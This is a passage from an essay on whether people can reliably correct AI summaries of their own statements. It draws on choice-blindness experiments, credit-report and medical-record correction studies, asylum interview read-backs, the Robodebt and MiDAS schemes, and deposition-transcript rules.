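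These people were editing articles for six dollars or course credit, and the summaries were not about them. Some of the 16 may have thought the first summary was fine, although the researchers assumed that it always needed changes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about text boxes that an AI has already filled in. In one of the three groups that stayed in the study, everyone seemed to cut sentences and do little or no rewriting. People who edit only by cutting can remove an invented concession but can't restore the missing timesheets.

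AI wording can also influence the person who works with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same kind of shift, and warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent it. The effect could be weaker on parties, because they would be checking a text rather than composing one. But a party that adopts most of an AI's phrasing may also adopt some of its slant.

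### Do real stakes make people more careful?

None of the participants in these experiments had $40,000 at stake. Sauerland and colleagues doubt that their participants believed the alibis would go to the police, and accept that real suspects might pay closer attention. They add that real suspects would also be under more stress, which makes remembering harder.

People seem to notice more when a change accuses them of something. In an earlier experiment, described by Cochran and colleagues, people reported how often they had done things like shoplifting or cheating in an exam. The experimenter then altered two answers, for example from "never" to "sometimes". People missed only about 15 percent of these changes, or 36 percent when a week had passed. But this may be because going from "never" to "sometimes" is a change of kind, which is easier to spot than a change of degree. *Warnings to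 Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) found something similar with police line-ups. Witnesses were more likely to notice a false record when they had picked nobody and it showed a pick than when it replaced the person they had picked with someone else.

Evidence is mixed on whether people notice more when they care more. In the park survey, people caught more reversals of their strongest opinions, but those reversals were also the largest changes on the scale. In the Swedish election experiment, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views did no better than anyone else. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* compared choices that were more and less relevant to the participants. Among 87 adolescents, the detection rates were 11 and 10 percent.

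Cochran and colleagues describe a criminal case which shows that people can miss errors in a record of their own answers even when the stakes are high. In 2003, someone shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband at a campsite, and her husband died. Hilde could not pick Samuel Lawson out of a photo line-up, but in hospital, medicated and unable to speak, she answered leading questions from the police that pointed to him. She later had no memory of that interview. She had every reason to want the right man convicted, yet after reviewing her answers she came to believe them, and at the trial she said that she "always knew it was him". Lawson was convicted in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. Her injuries make this an extreme case, and the false record came from suggestive questioning, not a copying error.

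Unlike most of these participants, parties have usually been dealing with their case for months. It is reasonable to expect the subcontractor to catch a summary that reverses its main claim. The experiments give much less reason to expect it to catch omissions or errors in dates and minor concessions.

### Helping people notice more

A general warning that the summary may contain mistakes is the easiest measure, but it probably isn't enough. In the line-up experiment by Sagana and colleagues, 119 people picked suspects from photographs and explained their choices two days later. The researchers had altered two of the four choices and, before the explanations, warned some people that procedural errors can occur. By the published estimates, the warned group noticed about 31 percent of the alterations at the time, compared with 14 to 19 percent in the other groups. By the end of the questioning,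 however, the warned group had noticed no more alterations than the others, so the warning seems to have helped people speak up sooner.

People identified more of the alterations when asked specific questions. Across all the groups, they noticed 19 percent unprompted. The total reached 61 percent after the researchers asked whether anything had seemed strange, then said that some participants had seen altered choices and asked which of theirs were wrong. Some of the later answers could have been lucky guesses, since half of the choices were wrong. But the alibi experiment suggests that guessing isn't the main explanation. Similar questions in that experiment led people to identify 59 more altered statements and reject only nine accurate ones, although half of the statements were accurate.

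The form of the question also matters. The interviewers in the witness experiments asked about each altered detail in a way that assumed it was correct. For instance, they would say that the statement described the victim as normal weight, and ask for an estimate in kilograms. Such a question can lead the witness to build on the error. Whoever runs a party check should ask whether the claim is right. It would be better still to ask "When did the supervisor give the instruction?" before showing the summary, and then point out any difference. The party's answer would then be independent of the AI's wording, and the question would be less likely to plant a false memory.

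People may also sense errors that they don't report. In the line-up experiment, average confidence in a choice fell from 69 to 44 percent after people saw an altered version of it, but only from 71 to 66 percent when the choice was unaltered. People objected to 19 percent of the alterations at the time, so even if their confidence in those choices had fallen to zero, the average would have dropped by only about 13 points, not 25. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports pupil-size evidence that people detect some swaps without saying so. A party check could ask how sure the party is about each sentence, and a clerk could compare the sentences the party doubts with the file.

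None of these experiments let people compare the altered text with the original. Sagana and colleagues' witnesses could open their statement on a computer, but the experimenter had replaced that copy as well. In a party check, the original submission still exists, so the system could show the relevant passage beside each claim in the summary, and the party wouldn't have to rely on memory. This should help most with wrong dates and invented concessions. It would not reveal omissions, because passages would appear only beside claims that the summary includes. To help parties find omissions, the system could also highlight the parts of the submission that the summary doesn't use.

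Parties also need enough time to read, as the people who rushed through ten AI summaries show. But how soon the summary arrives may matter more than how long they have to read it. Witnesses noticed far fewer changes after a month than after two days, so an institution that sends summaries promptly will probably get better corrections than one that sends them months later with a long deadline.

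## Records from institutions that let people correct their files

In the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers knew which answers were false because they had falsified them. Nobody knows exactly which entries in a real credit file or medical note are false. But real files affect people's lives, and some institutions have let people correct them for decades. Their records give some idea of how many people find mistakes, how many ask for a change and how many get one.

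### Credit reports

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on more than 200 million American adults. Lenders use these files to decide whom to lend to, and some landlords and employers use them too. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can dispute anything in their file. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

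Like an AI summary, a credit file is someone else's account of a person, and decision-makers read it instead of the underlying evidence. But a credit file mostly records facts, such as whether someone paid a bill late, so disputes are usually about whether those facts are correct rather than whether the file represents the person's case faithfully.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, tested this process in a study published in 2012. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes that study and a follow-up. Pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their reports, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. A total of 1,001 people took part. Each reviewed their reports from all three bureaus by telephone with a trained assistant.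 If they found an error that could affect their credit score, the assistant drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and send. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained the disputed reports again and had the scores recalculated.

| Outcome | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change | 206 | 21% |
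| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

About four in five people who disputed something got at least one change, and one in five moved into a category in which a lender might offer them a cheaper car loan. Nine people's scores fell. According to the FTC, most score changes were small, and only about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

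This is good evidence that people can improve a file that matters to them if they have help. It is weaker evidence about lending decisions, because the researchers recalculated scores but did not track how lenders used them.

The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This rule is practical but can miscount errors, because a bureau must delete a true entry it can't verify, and a lender can wrongly insist that a false entry is true. The figure of four in five is also generous, because it includes people who got only some of the changes they wanted. Just 97 of the 262 had all their disputes resolved. The bureaus changed 864 of the 1,561 disputed items whose outcome was known, or 55 percent.

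A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who still had unchanged items. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, but half of them planned to give up. Their most common reason was that the error wasn't important or didn't interest them, followed by a lack of time. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the result, and about half of those who remembered a reply said it gave no reason. Some had probably forgotten or thrown away a letter, but leaving people with this impression is unlikely to encourage them to use the correction system again.

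People also make mistakes about their own affairs. In the original study, 78 people had said that a credit account on their report wasn't theirs. When the researchers asked 51 of them again, 14 recognised the account or thought it might be theirs. The FTC reports this as 18 percent of the 78, but it is 27 percent of the people the researchers reached. An institution therefore needs evidence before it changes a fact, even when the person asking is sincere.

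Nearly all the successful corrections lasted. Of 202 people whose reports the researchers checked a year later, only two had a deleted item come back.

### Without an assistant

*Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a report by another US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), estimates that between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of people with active credit disputed entries in their credit reports in 2011. Among the FTC's participants, who went through their reports line by line with a trained helper, 26 percent did. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the participants could dispute errors that had built up over years, whereas the CFPB's estimate covers a single year. Even so, it suggests that a right to correct a file leaves many errors in place unless someone prompts people to use it.

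Before an error is corrected, a person must find out about it and take the trouble to dispute it, as Sandler (2021) explains in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*. Sandler studied a large sample of files from one bureau and found that disputed accounts had been on file for an average of more than two years before a dispute was marked on them, and nearly three years for student loans. Some of the errors may have appeared long after the account opened, but lenders could have relied on other errors for years.

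Sandler also suggests why people with low scores dispute more. Their reports may have more errors, but lenders also refuse them more often, and must tell them when a credit report was the reason. The refusal may therefore prompt many people to look at their reports. A party check would prompt them to look before the decision.

The number of people who find errors also depends on who looks and what they look for. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44 percent of the volunteers who checked their reports found at least one error. In the organisation's representative survey a year earlier, only 11 percent of people who had ever checked a report said they had found any. The volunteers had instructions on how to find errors, and some had probably joined because they already suspected one. They also counted mistakes in personal details, such as old addresses, which the FTC left out unless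 they could affect a score. None of these figures should be treated as the error rate of credit reports.

### What happens to a correction

At the time of the CFPB's 2012 study, the bureaus passed about 85 percent of account disputes to the lender that had supplied the information. They used an automated system called e-OSCAR, which reduced each dispute to one or two codes from a list of 29. In about a quarter of cases, the bureau added up to 255 characters of text. The lender generally never saw any documents the consumer had sent.

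The bureaus were therefore summarising people's corrections without letting them check the summaries. An AI system could easily do the same. If the subcontractor wrote two pages about the signed timesheets and the system gave the arbitrator only the sentence "the subcontractor disputes the summary", the correction would have achieved almost nothing. The credit industry later changed e-OSCAR so that lenders received the documents, and by the end of 2013 consumers could upload them online.

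More recent figures are harder to interpret. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts almost 4.8 million credit reporting complaints between January 2024 and June 2025. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* puts the total for 2025 alone at roughly 5.8 million. One person can send complaints to several companies at once, and credit repair firms and AI agents now add to the total, so the rise doesn't show that credit reports have become less accurate.

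The share of complaints that lead to a correction is no more reliable. The bureaus reported fixing nearly 25 percent of complaints in 2019 and less than 2 percent in 2021, according to the National Association of Realtors' description of an earlier CFPB analysis. In 2021 the bureaus began closing most complaints with what the CFPB calls administrative responses, and that change is a more likely explanation for the drop than complaints becoming so much worse in two years.

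The bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether a dispute took place. About 90 percent of people who complained that their report was wrong, or that a bureau had investigated badly, said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. In 2024 and early 2025, Equifax confirmed such an attempt in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was as high as the consumers'. An institution that introduces a party check could avoid this confusion by giving the party a dated copy of each correction and of the reply.

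### Medical notes

A doctor's note resembles an AI summary more than a credit file does, because it partly records what the patient said. In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients of three American health systems that let people read their notes online (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020). Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 21 percent had found what they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling errors. Of those, 42 percent called the mistake serious.

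Some records misstated what patients had said or what tests had found. A pianist saw a doctor about pain in one hand, but the note recorded that the patient had reported none. Other patients read that they had denied symptoms nobody had asked them about. In one case, the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, but the detailed report listed three. The patient noticed and told the doctor, who had read only the summary. According to the patient, this changed the treatment. The case is a strong argument for letting people see the summaries that others use to make decisions about them.

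Other mistakes were about facts that a patient would know, such as which eye needed surgery. Twenty-three patients found notes about somebody else.

Some groups found many more mistakes than others:

| Patients | Share who reported a mistake |
|---|---|
| High school education or less | 12.0% |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 25.6% |
| Spoke English at home | 21.5% |
| Spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home | 11.4% |
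| Did not work in health care | 19.4% |
| Worked in health care | 30.9% |

People with less education probably reported half as many errors as people with doctorates because they missed errors or were less willing to call something a mistake, rather than because their notes contained fewer. They may also have visited doctors less often, but a similar gap remained for serious mistakes after Bell and colleagues adjusted for health, age and the number of notes people had read. Any party check that relies on reading could therefore most help people who already read and argue well. A benefits office that introduced one would need to help the others, much as the FTC's assistants did.

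Bell and colleagues did not compare the reported mistakes with the medical records, so some may have been disagreements in which the doctor was right. Only 22 percent of those invited responded. In smaller surveys, a somewhat lower share of patients reported mistakes, such as 17.8 percent of 445 in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 12.4 percent of 210 in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*. Patient privacy kept the researchers in the second survey from finding out how many errors the records contained, so they could not tell whether the 12.4 percent reflected good records or poor checking.

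### Asking for a medical record to be changed

American patients have a legal right to request amendments to their medical records, although the provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. Hanauer and colleagues (2014) studied 818 such requests at the University of Michigan's health system, which approved about half of them. More than a quarter of the requests were to remove valid information, and the health system agreed to about a quarter of those.

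Patients very rarely ask for changes to their medical records. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a research review, reports that the number of patients who asked for changes was 0.2 percent of the number who asked to see their records.

| | Credit reports | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error | 26% of people who checked with help | 21% of people who had read their notes |
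| Formally asked for a change in ordinary life | 1.3% to 3.9% of people with active credit, in one year | 0.2% of the number who asked for access |
| Got a change | 79% of people who disputed with help got at least one | About half of requests |

These figures come from different groups of people, so multiplying them together would not give the share of errors that institutions correct. Many patients skip the formal process and just tell their doctor. One respondent to Bell and colleagues' survey told her doctor that a note wrongly said she did not carry a gene linked to breast cancer, and the doctor corrected it immediately. Others tried and failed, including one who wrote that they had "repeatedly attempted to fix this, STILL wrong". The survey didn't count how many patients asked for a correction or how many succeeded.

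People send a different mix of messages when responding is easier. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examines 1,655 comments that patients attached to their records. About 36 percent concerned errors, missing information or disagreements with the record, and 24 percent contained complaints, such as about a rude doctor. A text box under an AI summary would probably attract a similar mix, and someone would have to sort the comments before using them to measure the AI's accuracy.

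Patients' additions also need a clear label. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* discusses an EU proposal to let people add information, marked as coming from them, to their own health records. Such an entry resembles the attributed sentence in the subcontractor's case.

### Checking a transcript

Researchers who interview people sometimes send them the transcript to correct. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, tracked every change interviewees made to the transcripts of 51 interviews with senior figures in Canadian health care. The reviews added little to the transcripts' accuracy. Interviewees sometimes supplied a missing fact or clarified a point, but they could also delete useful material. The researchers were also left with a mix of edited and unedited interviews, which were harder to compare.

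The small gain in accuracy isn't surprising, because a verbatim transcript leaves little room for error when the typist doesn't have to decide what matters. An AI summariser does have to decide, so a party will probably find more to correct in a summary. But correcting summaries could cause similar losses. If an interviewee removes a frank remark, the transcript may better reflect what they now wish to say while becoming a less faithful record of what they said. An institution can avoid losing anything by keeping the original beside the corrected version.

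### Reading back an asylum interview

The stakes are much higher in an asylum interview, where an official may refuse protection because two versions of a story don't match. Under the EU's 2013 Asylum Procedures Directive, applicants must have a chance to comment on mistranslations and misunderstandings in the interview report before the authority decides. Often an interpreter reads the report back and the applicant confirms that it is right. If the applicant refuses to confirm it, the authority must record the applicant's reasons in the file but can still decide the case.

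This is a party check in almost every respect, and it has been part of ordinary procedure for years. It has two weaknesses that an AI version could share. The applicant usually hears the report instead of reading it, and people who listen to an altered record of their own words miss far more of the changes than people who read it. Asylum applicants may also be exhausted after hours of questions about the worst events of their lives.

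The other weakness is that the same interpreter often translates in both directions. Suppose an applicant says a cousin hid him, but the interpreter confuses two words and tells the official it was a brother. When the interpreter reads the report back, he may translate "brother" with the applicant's original word for "cousin", so the applicant confirms the report. A second interpreter or a recording would give a better chance of catching the error. The same applies when an AI system translates a claimant's statement, summarises it, and translates the summary back for the claimant to check.

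Confirming a report can also harm the applicant. If he later says at an appeal that it was his cousin, the judge may think he is contradicting a report he approved. Without the read-back, he could at least say that nobody had shown him the mistake. Some governments have begun to use AI to summarise asylum interviews, which creates another record that an applicant could later contradict.

### Errors that nobody reports

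A log of corrections contains only the errors that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. If a benefits office receives few corrections, nobody can tell from the log alone whether its summaries are accurate, claimants are missing the errors, or claimants have given up complaining.

One way to estimate the missing errors is to have two people check the same summaries separately. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose that parties find 24 errors in a batch of summaries, a clerk who compares the summaries with the submissions finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The clerk found half of the parties' errors, so the clerk probably finds about half of all errors, which makes the total about 60:

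total errors ≈ (found by parties × found by clerk) ÷ found by both = (24 × 30) ÷ 12 = 60

Together they found 42, so about 18 remain. The method assumes that an error that is hard for one checker to spot isn't especially hard for the other. But both will probably miss the same subtle omissions, so 18 is likely too low. The method also requires someone to decide first which reported errors are real.

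It is even harder to know how accurate files would be if people had no right to correct them. Lenders may keep better records because they expect disputes, in which case the right prevents errors that are never counted. Or credit bureaus may check less carefully because they rely on consumers to find errors. Comparing people who dispute with people who don't can't settle the question, because the two groups differ. In Sandler's data, people who disputed accounts had lower credit scores to begin with, and disputes were more common in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The disputers' scores rose by an average of 3 to 13 points when the dispute appeared, depending on the type of credit, but some of that rise might have happened anyway.

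The FTC study comes closest to an answer, because it compared each person's score before and after the disputes over a short period. But it had no comparison group of people who found errors and could not dispute them. An institution could create such a group by assigning party checks at random.

### Robodebt

In the systems described so far, if someone does nothing, the errors in their file stay there. Two governments went further and used people's failure to respond as a reason to take money from them.

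Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight because their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, it wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If the person didn't reply or left gaps, the software estimated the missing fortnightly earnings by spreading the annual income evenly over the period of employment on record, which could be the whole year.

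An invented case shows why this went wrong. A woman works from January to June, earning $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. From July to December she has no job and receives benefits. If her employer's record covers the full year, the software divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns $1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates that the government overpaid her, even though the figures she reported and the tax office's total were all correct.

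She could have ended up with the same debt even if she had replied. If the website showed her $26,000 and she confirmed it without entering her pay for each fortnight, the software would still have had to fill in the missing fortnightly figures. She would have confirmed a correct number without knowing what the government would infer from it. Asking parties to check an AI summary could mislead them in the same way if they are shown a sentence but not told how the decision-maker will use it.

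Before Robodebt, officials had often asked employers for pay records when a recipient didn't provide them. The scheme moved that work to the recipients, who had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme's letters as unclear and noted that they left out the dedicated helpline's number. Some people had moved, never received a letter, and first heard of the debt from a collection agency.

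In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

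### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent them a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. According to the claimants' account, as set out by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), they had ten days to answer. If they didn't, the system decided that they had committed fraud, often without any human involvement. The agency sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended.

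The claimants also said that MiDAS spread a person's pay evenly over three months, so someone who was out of work for part of that time could appear to have hidden earnings. The agency could demand the benefits back, add a fine of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the computer had made the finding of fraud and reversed about 93 percent of them. Some people in the reversed cases may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of it.

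An example with invented numbers shows that failing to answer the agency's questionnaire can be weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 5 percent of the people the system flags have committed fraud, and that 60 percent of them don't answer, perhaps because they hope the problem will go away. Half of the honest people don't answer either, because the questionnaire went to an account they no longer open. Out of 1,000 flagged people, 505 don't answer, of whom 30 committed fraud and 475 are honest. The chance that someone who didn't answer committed fraud is 30 ÷ 505, or about 6 percent, barely higher than the 5 percent the agency started with.

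The agency could infer more from silence if it knew that nearly all honest people had received the questionnaire, understood it and could easily answer. Michigan and Australia had little basis for assuming this. Both also saved effort when people didn't reply, because the software could close the case without anyone looking for evidence.

An institution that asks parties to check its AI summaries will face the same temptation, since some parties will never respond. It could mark those summaries "not checked by the party" and leave the burden of proof where it was. Then, if the subcontractor never opens the message containing its summary, the arbitrator would have no more reason to believe the claim that "the contractor never approved" the work than when the AI wrote it.

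## How parties can correct the record in their own favour

Marking a summary "not checked by the party" deals with people who never answer, but those who do answer usually want to win. They may practise selective correction, which means fixing the errors that hurt their case and leaving those that help it. The subcontractor, for example, will object to the words "never approved". But if the AI has also invented an email in which the supervisor confirmed his order, the subcontractor has good reason not to mention it. A bolder party may also ask for changes it knows are false.

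### Fewer errors, but on one side

A small model separates these two problems. Suppose a summary has *H* errors that hurt the party and *F* errors that help it. The party notices a share *d* of the errors, but asks for corrections only to the harmful ones, and each request succeeds with probability *a*. It also proposes *g* false changes in its own favour, each of which gets through with probability *b*. On average, this leaves:

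harmful errors = *H* − *a·d·H*

helpful errors = *F* + *b·g*

The total falls only if *a·d·H* is larger than *b·g*. But the total isn't all that matters, because errors can also favour one side. Call the number of helpful errors minus the number of harmful ones the "tilt". Then:

tilt = (*F* − *H*) + *a·d·H* + *b·g*

Suppose a summary has five errors of each kind, the party notices 60 percent of them, and all its true corrections succeed. The 60 percent figure is within the range that experiments with altered statements have measured.

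| What happens | Harmful errors | Helpful errors | Total | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the summary | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| The party corrects only harmful errors | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| It also proposes four false changes, and half succeed | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| An honest opponent then removes 60% of the helpful errors, false changes included | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the party has told no lies and the summary has three fewer errors, but the record now favours the party. True corrections and false changes can both shift the record this way. If the arbitrator gave every error the same weight, the errors would have cancelled out in the original summary but not in the corrected one. Decisions could therefore become less accurate even though the summary has fewer errors.

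Real errors rarely cancel out so neatly. If the case depends on the words "never approved", correcting them will help the arbitrator whatever happens to the other nine. In the model, all errors are also equally easy to spot.

A check by one party can reduce the tilt if the AI's draft was unfair to that party. With eight harmful errors and two helpful ones, selective correction moves the tilt from −6 to −1.2. In general, if the party proposes no false changes, the record ends up closer to balance only when *a·d·H* is less than twice the difference between *H* and *F*. With the numbers above, that means fewer than seven helpful errors for every ten harmful ones. A one-sided check is therefore most useful to someone whom the AI has described badly, and does the most damage to a draft that was balanced to begin with. (The Habermas Machine's revisions, which gave minorities more than their proportional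 weight, may be an example of the second case.)

### When opposed interests bring out the truth

In the last row of the table, the opponent doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake, but it removes most of the tilt by correcting the errors that the first party had a reason to leave. Economists have worked out when this kind of rivalry is reliable.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed, understands what the parties want and thinks strategically. Suppose the arbitrator knows that the crew fills in timesheets every day. If the subcontractor doesn't produce them, the arbitrator assumes they hurt the subcontractor's case. The subcontractor expects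 this, so it produces them all. Withholding only the worst ones would make the arbitrator suspect something at least as bad.

That reasoning is hard to apply to errors in a summary. The arbitrator can't assume that the subcontractor deliberately left in the false sentence about an email, because people overlook many errors in accounts of their own statements. Treating silence as an admission would punish careless readers along with dishonest ones.

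Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough either if the decision-maker is less informed or less shrewd. But it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and shrewdness if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. When only one firm can win the $40,000, each usually wants to show the facts that the other wants to hide. This fails when both firms want to hide the same fact. If nobody inspected the rerouted cables, neither firm may want the arbitrator to know, and neither will complain that the summary leaves it out.

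Their result also depends on the information being verifiable, meaning that the parties can withhold evidence but can't invent it. In the model above, this amounts to assuming that no false change succeeds. The closer an institution comes to meeting this condition, the more it can rely on the parties to correct each other.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who has a reason to look for evidence. Suppose an investigator's reward depends on the decision, and evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other. An investigator who has found a good argument for the subcontractor gains nothing by looking for an equally good one for the contractor, since it would cancel the first. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each benefits from finding evidence for their own side.

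This is an argument for letting both parties check the summary instead of leaving it to a clerk. The argument is weaker if the clerk is rewarded for each error found, whichever party the error favours. Advocates also conceal more, as Thibaut and Walker's experiments showed. The benefit of two advocates depends on both being present and reasonably capable.

If the contractor notices only 20 percent of the helpful errors instead of 60 percent, the final summary has 7.6 errors and a tilt of 3.6, which is hardly better than if the contractor had not taken part. A large firm with a lawyer could easily have this advantage over a tenant or a small supplier. The gap between readers in the survey of medical notes would matter in two ways here, because the better reader gets more of its harmful errors removed and also proposes more convincing changes.

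In many decisions, the affected person has no opponent. If a benefits office's summary of a disability claim makes the claimant sound more ill than her submission does, nobody has a reason to tell the office. The office could ask a second official to look for errors in the claimant's favour, but that official may become an adversary with far more experience than the claimant. It would be safer to ask the official to look for errors in both directions and to measure the work by errors found, not by money saved.

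When there is an opponent, the simplest remedy is to show it the other side's edits. Highlighting them saves the contractor from rereading the whole summary to find the one sentence that changed. If the contractor then catches 90 percent of the false changes but still catches 60 percent of the older errors, the summary ends up with 4.2 errors and a tilt of 0.2. This assumes the contractor knows the facts. If the subcontractor adds a conversation between its own foreman and a supplier, the contractor may have no way to tell whether it took place.

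The two firms could keep answering each other's edits indefinitely, and whoever goes last has an advantage. An institution could let both parties edit the original draft at the same time, show each the other's edits, and allow one reply limited to those edits. Some edits will contain medical details or trade secrets that the other side shouldn't see. The decision-maker would have to examine those more carefully, since nobody else can.

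### Sixty-four changes to a transcript

American courts have let witnesses correct the record of what they said for more than eighty years, and some witnesses have used corrections to change their evidence. Before a trial, lawyers can question a witness under oath in a deposition while a reporter takes down every word. Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then gives the witness 30 days to list any "changes in form or substance" and the reasons for them.

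*A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination* (Ruehlmann, 2012) begins with Linda Greenway, who sued the International Paper Company. After a deposition that filled more than two hundred pages, she returned a list of 64 changes. She halved distances, changed locations, and changed several answers from "no, sir" to "yes, sir" followed by long explanations. The judge struck out all the changes. He wrote that if witnesses could do this, they could answer without thinking and "then return home and plan artful responses".

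Other judges read the same rule differently. From strictest to most lenient, the main positions that Ruehlmann describes are:

| Court | What a witness may change |
|---|---|
| The Louisiana court in Greenway's case (1992) | Only the reporter's mistakes |
| Ninth and Tenth Circuits | Corrections, but not contradictions meant to create a factual dispute and so avoid losing before trial |
| Seventh Circuit (2000) | Anything that doesn't contradict the transcript, unless the reporter plausibly made a mistake |
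| Third Circuit (2010) | The judge may accept or refuse a contradiction, depending on the circumstances |
| Second Circuit (1997) | Anything, but the original answer stays in the record |

It isn't clear which view is most common. Ruehlmann finds that the lenient view prevails among trial courts, but that only one federal appeals court had adopted it. In *Senatore v. Holder*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted a survey of seven appeals courts in which a "clear majority" approved of striking out changes that were material or contradictory and lacked a convincing explanation. A 2020 Idaho State Bar presentation, however, says the most common approach is to allow the changes and attach them on a separate sheet. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has not explicitly chosen a side, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas.

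These cases show how hard it is to tell a correction from a second attempt at an answer, though they can't show how many witnesses abuse the rule, since judges see only disputed changes. In the Seventh Circuit's case, a man claimed that his employer had dismissed him because of his age. A witness had testified that the company chose whom to lay off by their "long-term potential", which sounds like a preference for the young. He later changed this to the long-term potential of the product lines the employees worked on. The court allowed the change, describing it as a move from what he said to what he meant. The transcript could not show whether he had misspoken or had realised that his first answer would harm the company's case.

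As a safeguard, lenient courts keep both versions of the testimony, so that the opponent can confront the witness with the original answer at trial. They can also reopen the deposition, sometimes at the expense of whoever made the changes. Texas's rules also preserve the original answers. According to South Texas College of Law's copy of *Rule 203.1. Signature and Changes* (1998), the witness writes the changes and reasons on a separate sheet and may not erase anything from the original transcript.

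The Third Circuit thought these safeguards "may often prove to be insufficient remedies". A witness who answers again in a reopened deposition has had weeks to prepare, perhaps with a lawyer, so the opponent can no longer get an unrehearsed answer.

Keeping both versions of an AI summary is easy, and an institution that deletes the original can't investigate later disputes. But keeping the original would deter lies less than it does in a deposition. A witness who changes a deposition transcript has the embarrassment of contradicting their own words, while a party who edits a summary is changing the AI's words and may be right to do so. The party's edit is embarrassing if it contradicts their own submission. The institution should therefore keep the submission with both summaries, and the system should show the arbitrator the relevant passage of the submission beside each edit.

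Putting everything on the same page gives the arbitrator more to read, when they wanted a summary in order to read less. It also leaves the false sentence in view, and an arbitrator who reads "never approved" with a line through it may still remember it. The main text could instead show the corrected sentence with a small mark, and the arbitrator could open the earlier version when an edit matters.

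Requiring a reason for each edit gives limited protection against self-serving changes. Ruehlmann describes courts that accept the lenient view in principle but reject particular changes because the witness gave no reasons, missed the 30-day limit or never asked to review the transcript. In one contract case, a witness said he thought his side was offering certain items for sale, then changed his answer to say he thought it was not. The court refused the change because it was late and he had not requested a review. Rules like these are easy to apply, but they are more likely to block an honest claimant filling in the form alone than a dishonest party whose lawyer meets the deadline and supplies a reason.

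### What the record is for

Greenway's judge assumed that the transcript should show what she had said, even if she had been wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union used similar reasoning in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and wanted to use data protection law to see his script. The court ruled that his answers were personal data. People normally have the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. But if that right covered every wrong statement, candidates could ask to correct their answers after the exam.

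The court held that candidates could not correct their wrong answers after the exam. Whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected them. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of a gap in their knowledge. The script could still be inaccurate if, for instance, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of the pages.

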